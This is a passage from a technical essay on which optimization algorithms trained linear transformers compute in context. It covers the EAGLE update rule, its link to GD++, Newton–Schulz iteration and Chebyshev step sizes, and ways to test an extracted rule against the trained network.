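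The units argument helps by fixing the slope against the norm at −2, which leaves only η to fit. Networks with six or eight layers would help more than further runs with four. One could fit η on the first few layers and write down the rule's predictions for the rest before comparing them with the trained weights.

### Rescaling the inputs

Training fixes the constants, so the network applies the same ones to every matrix, whereas the extracted rule computes the norm of each input. The difference shows when A, B and C are multiplied by a number c, which also makes the correct D c times larger. Under the extracted rule, every block scales with c in every layer, so the relative error stays the same. In the trained network, the first correction grows with c³, while the state it corrects grows only with c.

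The network will fail at some scale because its output is a polynomial in its input, so it can't divide by a norm. The test measures how far the norm can move before the network fails. The table shows a calculation for a problem with one number per block. It assumes four layers whose fixed constants follow the norm rule exactly, with η = 1 and γ = 1.9, and an A that starts at 0.7M.

| Inputs multiplied by | Relative error with fixed constants |
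|---|---|
| 0.01 | 97% |
| 0.1 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 1.5 | 10% |
| 2 | about 10¹⁹ times the correct answer |

Small inputs lose accuracy gradually because the steps become too short. Large inputs fail abruptly because, once A exceeds about 1.18M, each layer leaves it further outside the range the next layer's constants can handle, and the cubic update magnifies the excess.

This fits Lutz and colleagues' explanation that their training-loss spikes are failures on matrices with large norms. The norm has no upper limit in their data, so among 20 million matrices a few should be far outside the usual range. But a spike could also come from a training step that makes the weights worse. Running the spiking batch through weights saved well before the spike can help distinguish these causes. If a few matrices with large norms still account for a high loss, the data caused it. If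 the loss is normal, the weights are the more likely cause.

In the extracted algorithm, a wrong estimate of the norm matters much less. Lutz and colleagues multiplied η and γ by a common factor, which has the same effect as misjudging ‖A‖², and found little difference for factors between 0.2 and 2. However, they ran this test on 15 × 15 matrices and recorded the best result within 200 iterations, whereas a four-layer network has too few layers to recover from a bad start.

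### Fixed weights that adapt to noise

A network with fixed constants can adapt to its input if the constants multiply something that varies with the input. The networks in *Linear transformers are versatile in-context learners* adapt to noise in this way.

Their task is regression with 20 examples and ten features, where the amount of noise differs from problem to problem. When the noise is strong, the best method trusts the examples less. In one version of the network, Vladymyrov and colleagues allowed only diagonal weight matrices, with one shared value for the features and one for the label. Each layer then has four coefficients, each a sum over heads of products of one entry from each matrix:

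- ω_xx changes the features using the other examples' features.
- ω_yx changes the labels using the features, which gives the gradient step.
- ω_yy rescales the labels.
- ω_xy changes the features using the labels.

With a single head, ω_xx ω_yy always equals ω_xy ω_yx, so only three of the four ω values can vary freely. EAGLE's counterpart has only the first two because its W_QK ignores the C and D columns.

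The ω_yy term multiplies every label by 1 + ω_yy Σy², where the sum runs over the squared labels of the examples. If ω_yy is negative, labels shrink more in problems where they are larger. Noise makes labels larger, so noisier problems get more shrinkage, much as in ridge regression, which penalises large regression weights.

The effect of ω_xy takes two layers to appear. Suppose that the first layer has only ω_xy and the second only ω_yx. Leaving out one term that they assume to be small, Vladymyrov and colleagues show that the pair performs a gradient step of size

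−ω_yx (1 + ω_xy Σr²),

where the r are the errors that remain after the best possible linear fit. With 20 examples and ten features, Σr² is about 10 when the noise has standard deviation 1 and about 90 when it has standard deviation 3. If ω_xy were −0.01, the step would be nine times smaller in the noisier problem, although the weights are the same.

Training results suggest that these two coefficients are important. Networks without them performed about as well as ridge regression with a single assumed noise level. When noise levels were drawn from a continuous range, the diagonal networks matched those with full matrices. But the explanations above describe layers with one active coefficient each, while a trained layer can use all four at once, so the effects may be harder to separate.

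Anyone extracting the algorithm should note what each constant multiplies before plotting it, because a trend in ω_yx alone could look like a schedule of step sizes when the actual step also depends on ω_xy and on the noise in each problem.

### Learned step sizes and Chebyshev polynomials

Per-layer constants are best explained in networks whose algorithm is known from the start. In unrolled gradient descent, researchers write out T steps as a network with T layers and train only the step sizes γ₁ to γ_T. The trained step sizes often zigzag between large and small values, and gradient descent converges much faster with them than with the best constant step size.

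Takabe and Wadayama (2020), in *Convergence Acceleration via Chebyshev Step*, explain these values. Suppose that gradient descent solves a problem whose matrix has eigenvalues between λ₁ and λₙ. After T steps, it has multiplied the error in a direction with eigenvalue λ by

(1 − γ₁λ)(1 − γ₂λ) ⋯ (1 − γ_Tλ).

This is a polynomial in λ that equals 1 at λ = 0 and should be as small as possible between λ₁ and λₙ. Chebyshev polynomials solve this classical problem, and the resulting step sizes are

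γₜ = 1 / [ (λₙ + λ₁)/2 + ((λₙ − λ₁)/2) cos((2t + 1)π/2T) ], for t = 0, …, T − 1.

For eigenvalues between 1 and 9 and two steps, the formula gives step sizes of 0.13 and 0.46. The second would triple the error in the strongest direction if used alone, but the first removes most of the error there. Together they leave at most 47% of the error in any direction, while two steps of the best constant size, 0.2, leave up to 64%.

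Because multiplication gives the same result in any order, the order of the steps doesn't affect the final error. The zigzag therefore says little about the algorithm. Takabe and Wadayama found that it depended on the starting values and on their training scheme, which added one layer at a time. They sorted the step sizes before comparing them with the formula. For networks with 6 and 15 steps, the learned values from five runs agreed with each other and were close to the Chebyshev values, especially for the smaller steps. A plot against depth would have hidden this match. (Sorting wouldn't be legitimate for EAGLE, because each layer changes A and the order of the steps matters.)

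The learned steps don't match the Chebyshev steps exactly. After six steps, the worst-case factor (the largest fraction of any error component that remained) was 0.262 for the constant step, 0.074 for the learned steps and 0.029 for the Chebyshev steps. A good explanation is that the Chebyshev formula minimises the worst case, whereas training minimises the average error and so favours the range where most eigenvalues lie. *Theoretical Interpretation of Learned Step Size in Deep-Unfolded Gradient Descent*, by the same researchers, proves that the training loss puts an upper limit on the worst-case factor. This helps explain why training also improves the worst case, but doesn't imply that it finds the Chebyshev steps.

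This is stronger evidence than the EAGLE fit because the formula predicts up to 15 values from two known eigenvalues without fitting any constant. But Takabe and Wadayama kept the matrix fixed during each training run, so the learned steps encode the range of its eigenvalues. A matrix with a different range requires new steps computed from the formula.

In *Learning to Discover Iterative Spectral Algorithms*, Liu, Balabanov and colleagues (2026) use a network that computes the coefficients for every step instead of storing them as constants. Its input is rough estimates of a few eigenvalues of each new matrix. Some of the resulting polynomials have ripples of nearly equal height, which is characteristic of a Chebyshev solution. One can vary the eigenvalue estimates and see how the coefficients change, which isn't possible in a transformer with frozen constants.

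### A proof for the heavy-ball method

With enough assumptions, one can prove which constants training will find. Cai and Cao (2026), in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, do this for the heavy-ball method, a faster version of gradient descent that repeats part of the previous move:

w_{t+1} = w_t − α_t · gradient + β_t (w_t − w_{t−1}).

The network is a single linear attention layer that estimates the weights w of a regression problem. It runs up to T times, adding each new estimate to its input. This loop is a simple model of chain of thought (CoT), the intermediate reasoning steps of language models. Each estimate is marked with its step number, so the same network weights can apply different constants at different steps. Training first makes the network imitate gradient descent with a fixed step size, then rewards it for getting close to the true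 w at every step. Training includes no examples of the heavy-ball method.

The proof, like the Chebyshev argument, uses polynomials. Every estimate is a polynomial in the examples' covariance matrix, applied to the true weights. Among all polynomials of a given degree that vanish at zero, the one with the smallest average error is exactly the heavy-ball estimate with the best α_t and β_t. A network that comes close to the smallest possible loss must therefore produce nearly the same estimates. The constants α_t and β_t vary with the step because the best polynomial changes with its degree.

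The theorem relies on restrictive assumptions. Almost all weights start at zero, the few others start at chosen values, and one block stays frozen at zero throughout. Training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. There are at least ten examples per feature, and the number of reasoning steps grows only with the fourth root of the logarithm of the number of features. For a million features that root is about 1.9, so apart from an unspecified constant factor, the theorem covers very few reasoning steps. It also applies only to the second half of them, and the network runs one step behind the heavy-ball method.

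Cai and Cao dropped most of these assumptions in their experiments. They started from small random weights, froze none of them, trained with Adam and used 24 steps with two examples per feature. With 12 and 16 features, the network closely matched a well-tuned heavy-ball method. Without the step markers, it did about as well as gradient descent. When they skipped the imitation stage and started from random weights, training failed. The special starting weights therefore seem to matter more for the proof than for the result, but the imitation stage is necessary in practice.

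Discovering the heavy-ball method from these weights alone would be hard. Many off-diagonal entries in the 24 × 24 block that links the steps are clearly non-zero, and the block lets each step use all earlier estimates instead of just the last two. Cai and Cao identified the method by comparing its estimates with the network's. Extracting it from the weights would also require showing how those entries combine into α_t and β_t.

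### A sign rule instead of a formula

Sometimes the constants follow only a loose pattern. The softmax network in the RAPID study has 30 layers, each with two constants, here called g (from W_QK) and a (from W_VP). With softmax, g and a can be interpreted separately.

Lutz and colleagues report that a layer typically makes the linear system better conditioned when its constants g and a have opposite signs and a is between −1 and 1. Across training runs, 80% of layers met both conditions, and the median such layer lowered the condition number for 95.5% of test problems. If the signs were random, half of the layers would have opposite signs, so 80% is a clear tendency, but one layer in five doesn't fit this rule. The rule also doesn't determine how large the constants should be, and Lutz and colleagues designed RAPID's step size themselves.

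The constant a multiplies attention weights that sum to one in each row, so it has no units and could be the same at any scale. But g multiplies XXᵀ, the matrix of dot products between the examples, so any rule for g that works at every scale must divide by a measure of the size of XXᵀ. A next step would be to plot g‖XXᵀ‖ against depth, which would give 30 points, enough to show whether the product stays constant or follows a trend.

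## Deriving the update rule from the simplified weights

In block form, the simplified weight products of a layer in the unconstrained EAGLE networks are:

```
W_QK = [ α₁I   0 ]        W_VP = [ α₂I   0  ]
       [  0    0 ]               [  0   α₃I ]
```

The upper-left blocks act on the columns of A and B, and the lower-right blocks on the columns of C and D. The update rule then follows from matrix multiplication alone.

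### Multiplying out one layer

The layer formula is Z' = Z + (Z W_QK Zᵀ ⊙ M) Z W_VP. Since W_QK ignores the columns of C and D, the scores are dot products between rows of A and B:

```
Z W_QK Zᵀ  =  α₁ [ AAᵀ  ABᵀ ]
                 [ BAᵀ  BBᵀ ]
```

The mask sets the right-hand column of blocks to zero. The other factor, Z W_VP, is the state with A and B multiplied by α₂ and C and D by α₃. The correction that the layer adds to Z is therefore

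```
[ α₁α₂ AAᵀA   α₁α₃ AAᵀC ]
[ α₁α₂ BAᵀA   α₁α₃ BAᵀC ]
```

In the trained networks both products of constants are negative, with sizes of about η/‖A‖² and γ/‖A‖². Writing ρ for 1/‖A‖² gives the EAGLE update:

A ← A − ηρ AAᵀA

B ← B − ηρ BAᵀA

C ← C − γρ AAᵀC

D ← D − γρ BAᵀC

All four right-hand sides use the old values.

In the computation-limited regime, the leading blocks are multiples of SSᵀ instead of the identity. The same multiplication then gives A ← A − ηρ(AS)(AS)ᵀ(AS)Sᵀ and C ← C − γρ(AS)(AS)ᵀC, with ρ = 1/‖AS‖². The updates of B and D change in the same way.

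### The sign of D

In the example with A = 2, B = 6 and C = 5, the correct answer is 15. With γ = 1, the first step gives D = −(1/4)·6·2·5 = −15, so the rule computes the answer with the wrong sign.

Lutz and colleagues write the update of D with a minus sign in their main text and with a plus sign in their convergence proof. The two versions give the same numbers with opposite signs, because no other block uses D. But only the minus version matches the trained weights, because C and D occupy the same columns of Z. α₃ therefore multiplies both, and a layer that subtracts from C must also subtract from D.

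Flipping the sign of the output fixes this. Von Oswald and colleagues multiply the final entry by −1, Ahn and colleagues include the minus sign in their definition of the network's prediction, and Lutz and colleagues read the prediction with a negative sign in the RAPID study. Anyone who reimplements EAGLE from the main text has to flip the sign too.

### How the answer moves from C to D

Suppose that B = WA for some matrix W. The update multiplies both A and B on the right by I − ηρAᵀA, so B = WA still holds after every layer. The change in D is then

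−γρ BAᵀC = −γρ W AAᵀC,

which is W times the change in C. The difference D − WC therefore never changes. Write C₀ for the original C. D starts at zero, so at every depth

−D = WC₀ − WC.

WC₀ is the correct answer, and WC is the remaining error. The rule solves the problem by shrinking C to zero. Whatever it subtracts from C, it multiplies by −W and adds to D. If A has low rank, part of C may never shrink, but the Nyström choice of W maps that part to zero. If the data are noisy, B = WA no longer holds, but the argument needs only BAᵀ = WAAᵀ, which still does, so −D approaches the Nyström estimate.

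This also explains a remark in *Linear transformers are versatile in-context learners* that such networks predict the negative of the answer more easily than the answer itself. To produce the answer with a plus sign, the layers would have to enlarge C, and D would be correct only when the relevant part of C had exactly doubled, so any further layer would overshoot. To produce the negative, the layers shrink C toward zero, which is much easier because the corrections vanish as C approaches zero.

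The singular values of A determine how quickly C shrinks. Along a direction with singular value σ, one layer multiplies C by 1 − γρσ², as gradient descent does with its error. If A stayed fixed, the rule would be gradient descent, and C would shrink extremely slowly along directions with small σ. But the layer also changes σ to σ(1 − ηρσ²), which shrinks large singular values by a larger fraction than small ones. This brings the singular values closer together, so the next update shrinks C at more similar rates across directions.

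For example, suppose A has singular values 1 and 0.1, with η = 1/3 and γ = 1. The first step reduces them to 0.667 and 0.0997, so κ falls from 10 to 6.7. The same step removes all the error in the strong direction but only 1% of the error in the weak one. The table tracks the weak direction under this update rule and under gradient descent, which leaves A unchanged.

| Steps | κ of A | Error left, EAGLE | Error left, gradient descent |
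|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 6.7 | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 97% | 98% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 92% | 97% |
| 4 | 2.1 | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 64% | 95% |
| 6 | 1.18 | 36% | 94% |
| 7 | 1.04 | 10% | 93% |
| 8 | 1.002 | 0.7% | 92% |
| 9 | 1.000004 | 0.002% | 91% |
| 10 | 1.00000000003 | 0.00000002% | 90% |

EAGLE and gradient descent are almost equally slow for the first few steps. EAGLE speeds up once κ is close to 1, and gradient descent would need about 2,200 steps to get as far as EAGLE does in ten.

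### The link to Newton–Schulz

With η = 1/3, each step shrinks the largest singular value by a third. If one rescales A to norm 1 after every step, the update becomes

A ← ½(3I − AAᵀ)A,

which turns each singular value x into (3x − x³)/2. This is the Newton–Schulz iteration, which *Cost-free Spectral Estimation for Adaptive Newton--Schulz in Matrix Optimizers* (2026) traces to work by Kovarik in 1970 and by Björck and Bowie in 1971.

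*Accelerating Newton-Schulz Iteration for Orthogonalization via Chebyshev-type Polynomials* (2025) explains that iterations of this kind converge to UVᵀ, where A = UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition. UVᵀ has the same singular vectors as A, with every non-zero singular value set to 1. The appendix of the EAGLE study is therefore misleading when it calls the update rule an iteration for approximate matrix inversion. The Newton–Schulz method for inverses is a different iteration, the matrix version of x(2 − ax).

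The inverse appears in D instead. After several layers, −D equals BAᵀPC, where A, B and C are the original blocks and P is a polynomial in AAᵀ that approximates its inverse. The corresponding polynomial for the remaining error has degree 1 after one layer, 4 after two, 13 after three and 40 after four. Gradient descent raises this degree by one per step, so it takes 40 steps to reach the degree EAGLE reaches in four layers.

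The same appendix also derives the Newton–Schulz form with η = 1 and γ = 3, but it defines ρ as 1/(3‖A‖²). In the notation used here, those steps are η = 1/3 and γ = 1, so the apparent match between the appendix's η = 1 and the trained value comes from the different definition of ρ.

### The convergence theorem

Lutz and colleagues prove that with η = 1/3, γ = 1 and the exact norm of A at every step, EAGLE comes within ε of the Nyström estimate after a number of steps of order

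log κ + log log(1/ε).

The sizes of W and C appear only inside the double logarithm. The theorem covers any matrix X, including noisy ones and those in which A has low rank.

The error is WC, so the proof only has to show that C shrinks in the directions that matter. The eigenvectors of AAᵀ never change, and each eigenvalue λ becomes λ(1 − ηρλ)². For η up to 1/3, this function keeps the eigenvalues in the same order, so the proof needs to track only the largest eigenvalue and the smallest non-zero one.

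While κ is large, each step divides it by almost 1.5, which explains the log κ term. A tenfold increase in κ adds about six steps, but multiplies the number of gradient descent steps by 100. Near the end, if the condition number of AAᵀ is 1 + θ, the next step reduces θ to at most ¾θ² and leaves at most a fraction θ of the error. The error therefore shrinks by a larger factor with every step, which explains the double logarithm.

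The appendix has an error in its analysis of the first phase. Its formula allows 11 steps for κ = 1,000, but dividing 1,000 by 1.5 eleven times still leaves about 12. The proof drops a factor of three between two lemmas, so the coefficient of the logarithm should be 9/5 instead of 3/5. The order of growth is still correct.

*Linear transformers are versatile in-context learners* had already proved this rate for GD++, also with a step of 1/3. In that proof, the early layers only improve the conditioning, and the last layer takes a single gradient step. Lutz and colleagues' proof has every layer do both, as the trained networks do, and extends the result to several outputs.

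### The gap between the trained and the proven constants

The trained networks have η ≈ 1 and γ ≈ 1.9, which the theorem doesn't cover. The EAGLE study doesn't examine the effect of this difference, so the calculations in this part are not from that study.

In the one-number example, using the trained constants with the input's exact norm made the estimate 90% too large and reduced A to zero, which made the error permanent. When A has several singular values, each step reduces the largest remaining one to zero and makes the error in its component of the estimate permanent. In the example with singular values 1 and 0.1, A is zero after two steps, and the two components of the estimate are 90% and 88% too large.

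The damage comes from combining the two constants. With η = 1 and γ = 1, each step would remove all the error in the strongest direction, along with its singular value. In exact arithmetic, this would solve a rank-10 problem in at most ten steps.

The trained network avoids the problem for most inputs because its constants match the largest norm in a batch, M, and most matrices have a smaller norm. In the earlier four-layer calculation, a singular value of 0.7M left an error of 0.5%, whereas a value of 0.95M leaves 19% and a value of M leaves 90%.

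Lutz and colleagues tested how sensitive EAGLE is to its step sizes. They scaled both constants together and also changed the ratio γ/η by factors between 0.2 and 2 while keeping the product fixed, and performance hardly changed. They probably started from the theorem's constants, in which case the largest η in either test was about 0.75. The tests therefore support the theorem's constants but don't cover the trained ones.

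Training may have led to such large steps because the theorem's constants make slow progress on the training matrices, reducing κ only from around 1,000 to about 200 in four steps. For directions much weaker than the strongest, four layers with the trained constants remove about 35 times as much error as four with the theorem's. A direction with a singular value of 0.01M, for example, loses about 7% of its error instead of 0.2%.

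One can even estimate the best constants for a single layer. Suppose that the singular values of A lie between ℓM and M. The update narrows this range most, in ratio, when it sends both ends to the same value, which happens for

η = 1/(1 + ℓ + ℓ²).

For C, the step γ = 2/(1 + ℓ²) minimizes the worst-case error. When the singular values span a very wide range, ℓ is close to 0 and the formulas give η ≈ 1 and γ ≈ 2. When all singular values are equal, ℓ is 1 and they give η = 1/3 and γ = 1. The trained constants are close to optimal at the start of the process, while the theorem's constants are optimal at the end.

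For κ = 1,000, the formula for η gives values between 0.98 and 1 in all four layers, so it also explains why the trained η is nearly constant. The agreement can only be approximate because the formulas minimise the worst case in one layer at a time, while training minimises the average error after the last layer.

von Oswald and colleagues provide an independent check. They trained GD++ networks that apply one layer twice, on regression problems with different numbers of examples. For each setting they reported the trained coefficient of the conditioning step and the range of eigenvalues across 10,000 problems. Multiplying the coefficient by the largest eigenvalue gives η.

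| Examples per problem | Smallest and largest eigenvalue | η from the formula | Trained η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 0 and 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.097 and 7.7 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 0.67 and 10.8 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 2.87 and 17.2 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

The trained values are 14% to 21% lower but follow the same trend. Von Oswald and colleagues made a similar comparison, and their analysis also gave slightly larger values than training. They suggested that the analysis left out how the eigenvalues are distributed within the range.

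Numerical analysts have had the same idea. *The Polar Express* (2025) notes that Newton–Schulz starts slowly and recommends adapting the polynomial at each step to the current range of singular values. For singular values between 0.1 and 1, four adapted cubic steps reduce the bound on κ from 10 to 4.1, 1.9, 1.16 and then 1.008. With the fixed step η = 1/3, κ is still 2.1 after four steps.

### Messages between machines

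In the distributed regime, each machine's attention head computes its scores only from local data, but its W_VP can write to every machine. With two machines, the matrix for machine 1 has this form:

```
                     to machine 1       to machine 2
                     A, B    C, D       A, B    C, D
from     A, B      [ α₂I      0          0       0  ]
machine 1  C, D    [  0      α₃I         0      α₃I ]
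```

The left half is the same as in the unconstrained network, so machine 1 applies the EAGLE update to its own data. The right half describes what machine 1 sends to the other machine. The zeros mean that it sends nothing to the other machine's A and B. The block α₃I adds machine 1's correction of C and D to the other machine's copy, with the same factor that machine 1 uses for its own copy, so all copies of C and D stay identical.

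If A₁, A₂, … are the machines' parts of A, the total correction to C is proportional to (A₁A₁ᵀ + A₂A₂ᵀ + …)C, and the sum in brackets equals AAᵀ. Together, the machines therefore correct C as one machine holding all of A would, but each conditions its part of A using only its own columns. Lutz and colleagues write the algorithm with an average over the M machines, but the network sums the heads, so the trained constants must include the factor 1/M.

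With three machines of six columns each, a machine sends 40 numbers to each of the others per layer, while its own parts of A and B contain 120. Lutz and colleagues stress that nothing in the training penalised communication. The zeros are less surprising than this suggests, because the columns on different machines have no natural pairing. Reversing the signs of all columns of A and B on machine 1 produces an equally likely problem with the same answer. But it would also reverse anything that machine 1 added to machine 2's columns, so a fixed link between them would be arbitrary.

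Local conditioning has a cost, which a second theorem describes through a diversity index α. For a direction v of length one, take the squared length of its projection onto the space spanned by each machine's columns, and average over the machines. The smallest average over all directions is α. With η = 1/3, γ = 1, noiseless data and the same initial norm on every machine, the number of steps is of order

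log κ_max + (1/α) log(1/ε),

where κ_max is the largest condition number on any machine. The second term contains a single logarithm, so the rapid final phase is generally lost.

Suppose two machines hold one column each, and the columns are perpendicular and have length one. Each machine's data are perfectly conditioned, but α is 1/2, and averaging the two corrections only halves the error at each step. Lutz and colleagues write that perpendicular subspaces give α = 1, but under their definition such subspaces give at most 1/M. α reaches 1 only if every machine's columns span the whole space, in which case the faster convergence returns.

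### Gradient descent or Newton–Schulz?

Von Oswald and colleagues called this update GD++ in 2023 and interpreted it as gradient descent on data that the network transforms between steps. In 2025, Lutz and colleagues described it as a conditioning loop similar to Newton–Schulz, wrapped around direct prediction. When D is a single number, the two formulas are identical, so inspecting the weights can't distinguish the two interpretations. The choice between them matters because they lead to different expectations about speed and the values of the constants.

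Lutz and colleagues object that gradient descent improves a parameter, here W, and that nobody gave the network any such parameter during training. This is a weak argument, because a network can compute something without having been told about it. Their own appendix also supplies the parameter. They trained a modified network to output W itself in the one-output case, and extracted the update

W ← W − γρ(WA − B)Aᵀ,

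with A and B changing as in EAGLE. They note that WC₀ then equals EAGLE's prediction at every step. This is the ordinary gradient step for least squares, applied to data that become better conditioned from layer to layer.

They also object that earlier work separated the method into a conditioning phase and one final gradient step, while the trained network does both throughout. The proof in *Linear transformers are versatile in-context learners* does separate them. But von Oswald and colleagues' construction does both in every layer, and Ahn and colleagues explicitly describe an algorithm that takes gradient steps and improves the conditioning at the same time.

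The best argument for the newer description is the speed of convergence. Gradient descent on fixed data can't achieve a log log(1/ε) rate with any choice of step sizes, so the rate must come from the update of A. That update also uses none of the other blocks. Experiments on other transformers support the same description. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) reports that the number of gradient descent steps needed to match a layer grows exponentially with depth, while the number of steps of Iterative Newton, a second-order method, grows only linearly. The polynomial degrees of 1, 4, 13 and 40 would produce the same pattern.

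The trained networks don't run Newton–Schulz exactly. When the step uses the exact norm, the singular values settle at a common value only if η is below 1/2, and the trained value is about 1. Four layers improve the conditioning of A, but the iteration would not converge if it continued with the same constants.

Training deeper networks on the same data could show which description predicts more. If the layers follow an efficient conditioning schedule, η should fall from 1 towards 1/3 and γ from about 2 towards 1 as A becomes well-conditioned.

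The other is to retrain with the same distribution of A but with C lying mostly in the strong directions of A. If conditioning is itself the network's algorithm, η should stay the same, because the update of A doesn't involve C. If conditioning only serves the gradient steps, η should change, because the weak directions would hardly affect the prediction any more. A change seems more likely, since the training loss measures prediction error, not conditioning.

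## Checking that the rule is what the network computes

One can test an extracted rule by running it alongside the trained network it came from and checking whether the two agree. They can agree in several ways, most of which are possible even when the rule is wrong. The table lists five checks from weakest to strongest, each with an example of a wrong rule that would pass it.

| What agrees | A wrong rule that would still pass |
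|---|---|
| Final error | Any solver, stopped once it is as accurate as the network |
| Predictions on the same inputs | An exact solver, if the network's own errors are small |
| States after every layer | A rule that is wrong only in a small block, or in a term that the training data keep small |
| Responses to changed inputs | A rule whose constants depend on the wrong quantity, if the changes are too small to show it |
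| Failures outside the training range | A rule that diverges at the same point for a different reason |

No check can separate two descriptions of the same formula, such as GD++ and EAGLE for a single missing number.

### Errors and predictions

Equal final error is weak evidence that the network computes the rule, because every iterative solver passes through every level of accuracy as it converges. Gradient descent would match a four-layer network's error after some number of steps, whatever algorithm the network uses.

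Two accurate solvers always make similar predictions, so a close match alone doesn't show that the network computes the rule. Suppose the correct answers have a variance of 0.1, as in the EAGLE data, and two solvers make unrelated errors with a mean square of 0.001. Their predictions then have a squared correlation of about 0.98, the level reported in the RAPID study.

It is more informative to ask whether the rule makes the same mistakes as the network. A solver that always gives the correct answer differs from the network by exactly the network's own error. One can therefore compute

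1 − (mean squared difference between rule and network) / (network's mean squared error),

which is 0 for the exact solver and 1 for a perfect copy. For EAGLE, the reported squared prediction error of 0.00035 and the network's error of about 0.001 give 0.65. Taken at face value, the rule reproduces a good part of the network's mistakes, but not all of them.

### States after every layer

Lutz and colleagues also compared the states of the trained networks with those of the extracted rule. After each layer, they divided the squared Frobenius norm of the difference by the size of the state, presumably its number of entries. The table gives the averages over ten training runs, in units of 10⁻⁴.

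| Regime | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 | After layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 2.36 | 5.27 | 3.70 | 2.16 |
| Distributed | 0.62 | 1.40 | 1.28 | 1.32 |
| Computation-limited | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

All of these are below the network's own error of about 10 × 10⁻⁴, but that error is averaged over only the four entries of D, while these differences are averaged over the whole state. In the unconstrained regime the state has 400 entries, 360 of them in A and B. If the whole difference after layer 4 were in D, the mean squared difference there would be 0.0216, about twenty times the network's own error. The figure of 0.00035 for the predictions suggests that the difference in D is far smaller. Reporting each block separately would show how large it is.

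The falling numbers in the unconstrained row don't show that the match improves with depth either, because EAGLE shrinks A, B and C, which makes the later states much smaller. If the norm rule holds, the mean squared entry falls from about 0.1 to a few thousandths or less after four layers. A difference of 2.16 × 10⁻⁴ could then be 5% or more of that value.

For the table, Lutz and colleagues must have used constants close to those in the weights, which suit the largest norm in a batch. They can't have combined the trained constants (η ≈ 1 and γ ≈ 1.9) with each matrix's own norm, because that version overshoots by 90% in the strongest direction, which accounts for about half of the squared size of the answer. The resulting error in D would by itself add about 4 × 10⁻⁴ to the average after the last layer, nearly twice the total difference they found. The comparison therefore supports the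 block formulas, but not yet a solver that adapts to each input.

The rule matches the network most closely in the computation-limited case, where it also contains the most trained numbers because it keeps each layer's sketch. Each of those layers changes only five of 18 directions, which leaves less room for error.

The comparison includes no rival rule. Plain gradient descent would do badly, since it leaves A and B unchanged while the network shrinks them. After four layers, its average difference from the network would be about 0.08, several hundred times EAGLE's. That would be worth reporting, but a closer rival would be more useful. It could be the diagonal rule of Vladymyrov and colleagues, which has two further terms that depend on the labels. If adding such terms reduced the largest difference from 5.27 × 10⁻⁴ to 1 × 10⁻⁴, they would belong in the rule.

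### Responses to changed inputs

Von Oswald and colleagues compared single linear attention layers with one step of gradient descent. Each of their problems had ten examples with ten input features, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and one output. They chose the step size that gave gradient descent the lowest error over 10,000 problems, rather than fitting gradient descent to the network.

They then measured the distance between the two sets of predictions and compared their sensitivities, which are the derivatives of the prediction with respect to the query. The prediction of such a layer is linear in the query, so its sensitivity contains all the regression weights that the layer has inferred from the examples. They reported the distance between the sensitivities and the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine alone would be a poor test because one step from zero gives the same direction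 whatever the step size. The two sets agreed very closely on all these measures.

For inputs without a preferred direction, the optimal single-layer weights that Ahn and colleagues derived perform a step of gradient descent, so any well-trained single layer should learn to do the same. Testing a single layer also can't distinguish gradient descent from EAGLE, because both make the same first prediction and differ only in how they change the examples before the next step.

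When von Oswald and colleagues trained one layer and applied it twice, the network did better than two steps of plain gradient descent. During training, its sensitivities moved away from those of gradient descent and lined up with those of GD++. A network with five separate layers also matched GD++, but only after the researchers tuned a separate step size and conditioning constant for each step. This match is less impressive than the first because it required tuning ten numbers.

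The classification study also compared the sensitivities of its constrained and unconstrained networks, including sensitivity to the examples, which a derivative with respect to the query does not measure.

One can also change the state halfway through the network, and EAGLE makes precise predictions about the result. Setting C to zero after the second layer should stop D from changing, because every later correction to D contains C as a factor. If D still changes, W_VP must be moving numbers from the columns of A and B into those of D, through a block that the rule treats as zero. Adding a number to D halfway should change the final output by exactly that number. Any other result means that W_QK uses the columns of D. Each test checks a specific block of zeros and needs only a few lines of code.

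### Failures outside the training range

Von Oswald and colleagues also tested their networks on data unlike the training data. They multiplied the inputs by a factor α, multiplied the true regression weights by α, and drew inputs from normal, exponential and Laplace distributions. The performance of the single layer and of gradient descent deteriorated together.

A single layer could not fail this test on rescaled inputs. Its prediction is a polynomial in which every term has degree three, so multiplying the inputs and therefore their outputs by α multiplies the prediction by α³. One gradient step has the same property, so if the two agree at the training scale, they agree at every scale.

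The test becomes demanding with more layers, because four layers can produce terms up to degree 81, and doubling the data multiplies a term of that degree by about 2 × 10²⁴. Differences far too small to notice on the training data can dominate the output on larger inputs. In the experiments, networks that repeat one layer still matched GD++ far from the training range, but networks with five separate layers matched it less well.

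Clipping weakens the result for deep networks. For stability, the researchers clipped all values to between −10 and 10 after every step, both in the networks and in the gradient methods, so both errors level off at large α. Part of the resemblance therefore comes from the clipping. When comparing failures, it is better to record where each method starts to diverge, before any clipping takes effect.

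In another test, von Oswald and colleagues took a layer trained for a single application and applied it repeatedly, without changing the data. Both the layer and gradient descent soon diverged, because the best step size for one application is too large for many. When the researchers shortened every update to 75% of its length, the layer and gradient descent reduced the error equally well over 50 steps. Neither had been tuned for repeated use, so this agreement is some evidence that the layer computes gradient descent.

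For EAGLE, the corresponding test is to enlarge the matrices until the trained network fails. A rule with frozen constants should fail at the same point. If the rule still works there, it leaves out part of what the network computes.

### Averaging the weights

Two networks can reach the same error with different algorithms. Averaging their weights can sometimes reveal this. Consider two linear attention layers, and write P₁₂ for the correction that results from combining the first layer's W_QK with the second layer's W_VP. A layer with the averaged products computes

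¼ (P₁₁ + P₂₂ + P₁₂ + P₂₁).

Half of this consists of the mixed terms P₁₂ and P₂₁, which were not used in training either layer. If the average performs as well as the originals, the W_QK of one layer must work with the W_VP of the other. Two layers can have equal error without this being true, so the test adds information beyond a comparison of their errors.

Von Oswald and colleagues averaged the trained products W_QK and W_VP with those of a layer built by hand to perform gradient descent. A constant λ can move between the two products, so they had to fix it before averaging, as with averages over training runs. They did this by dividing each trained W_QK by the mean of its diagonal and multiplying W_VP by the same number.

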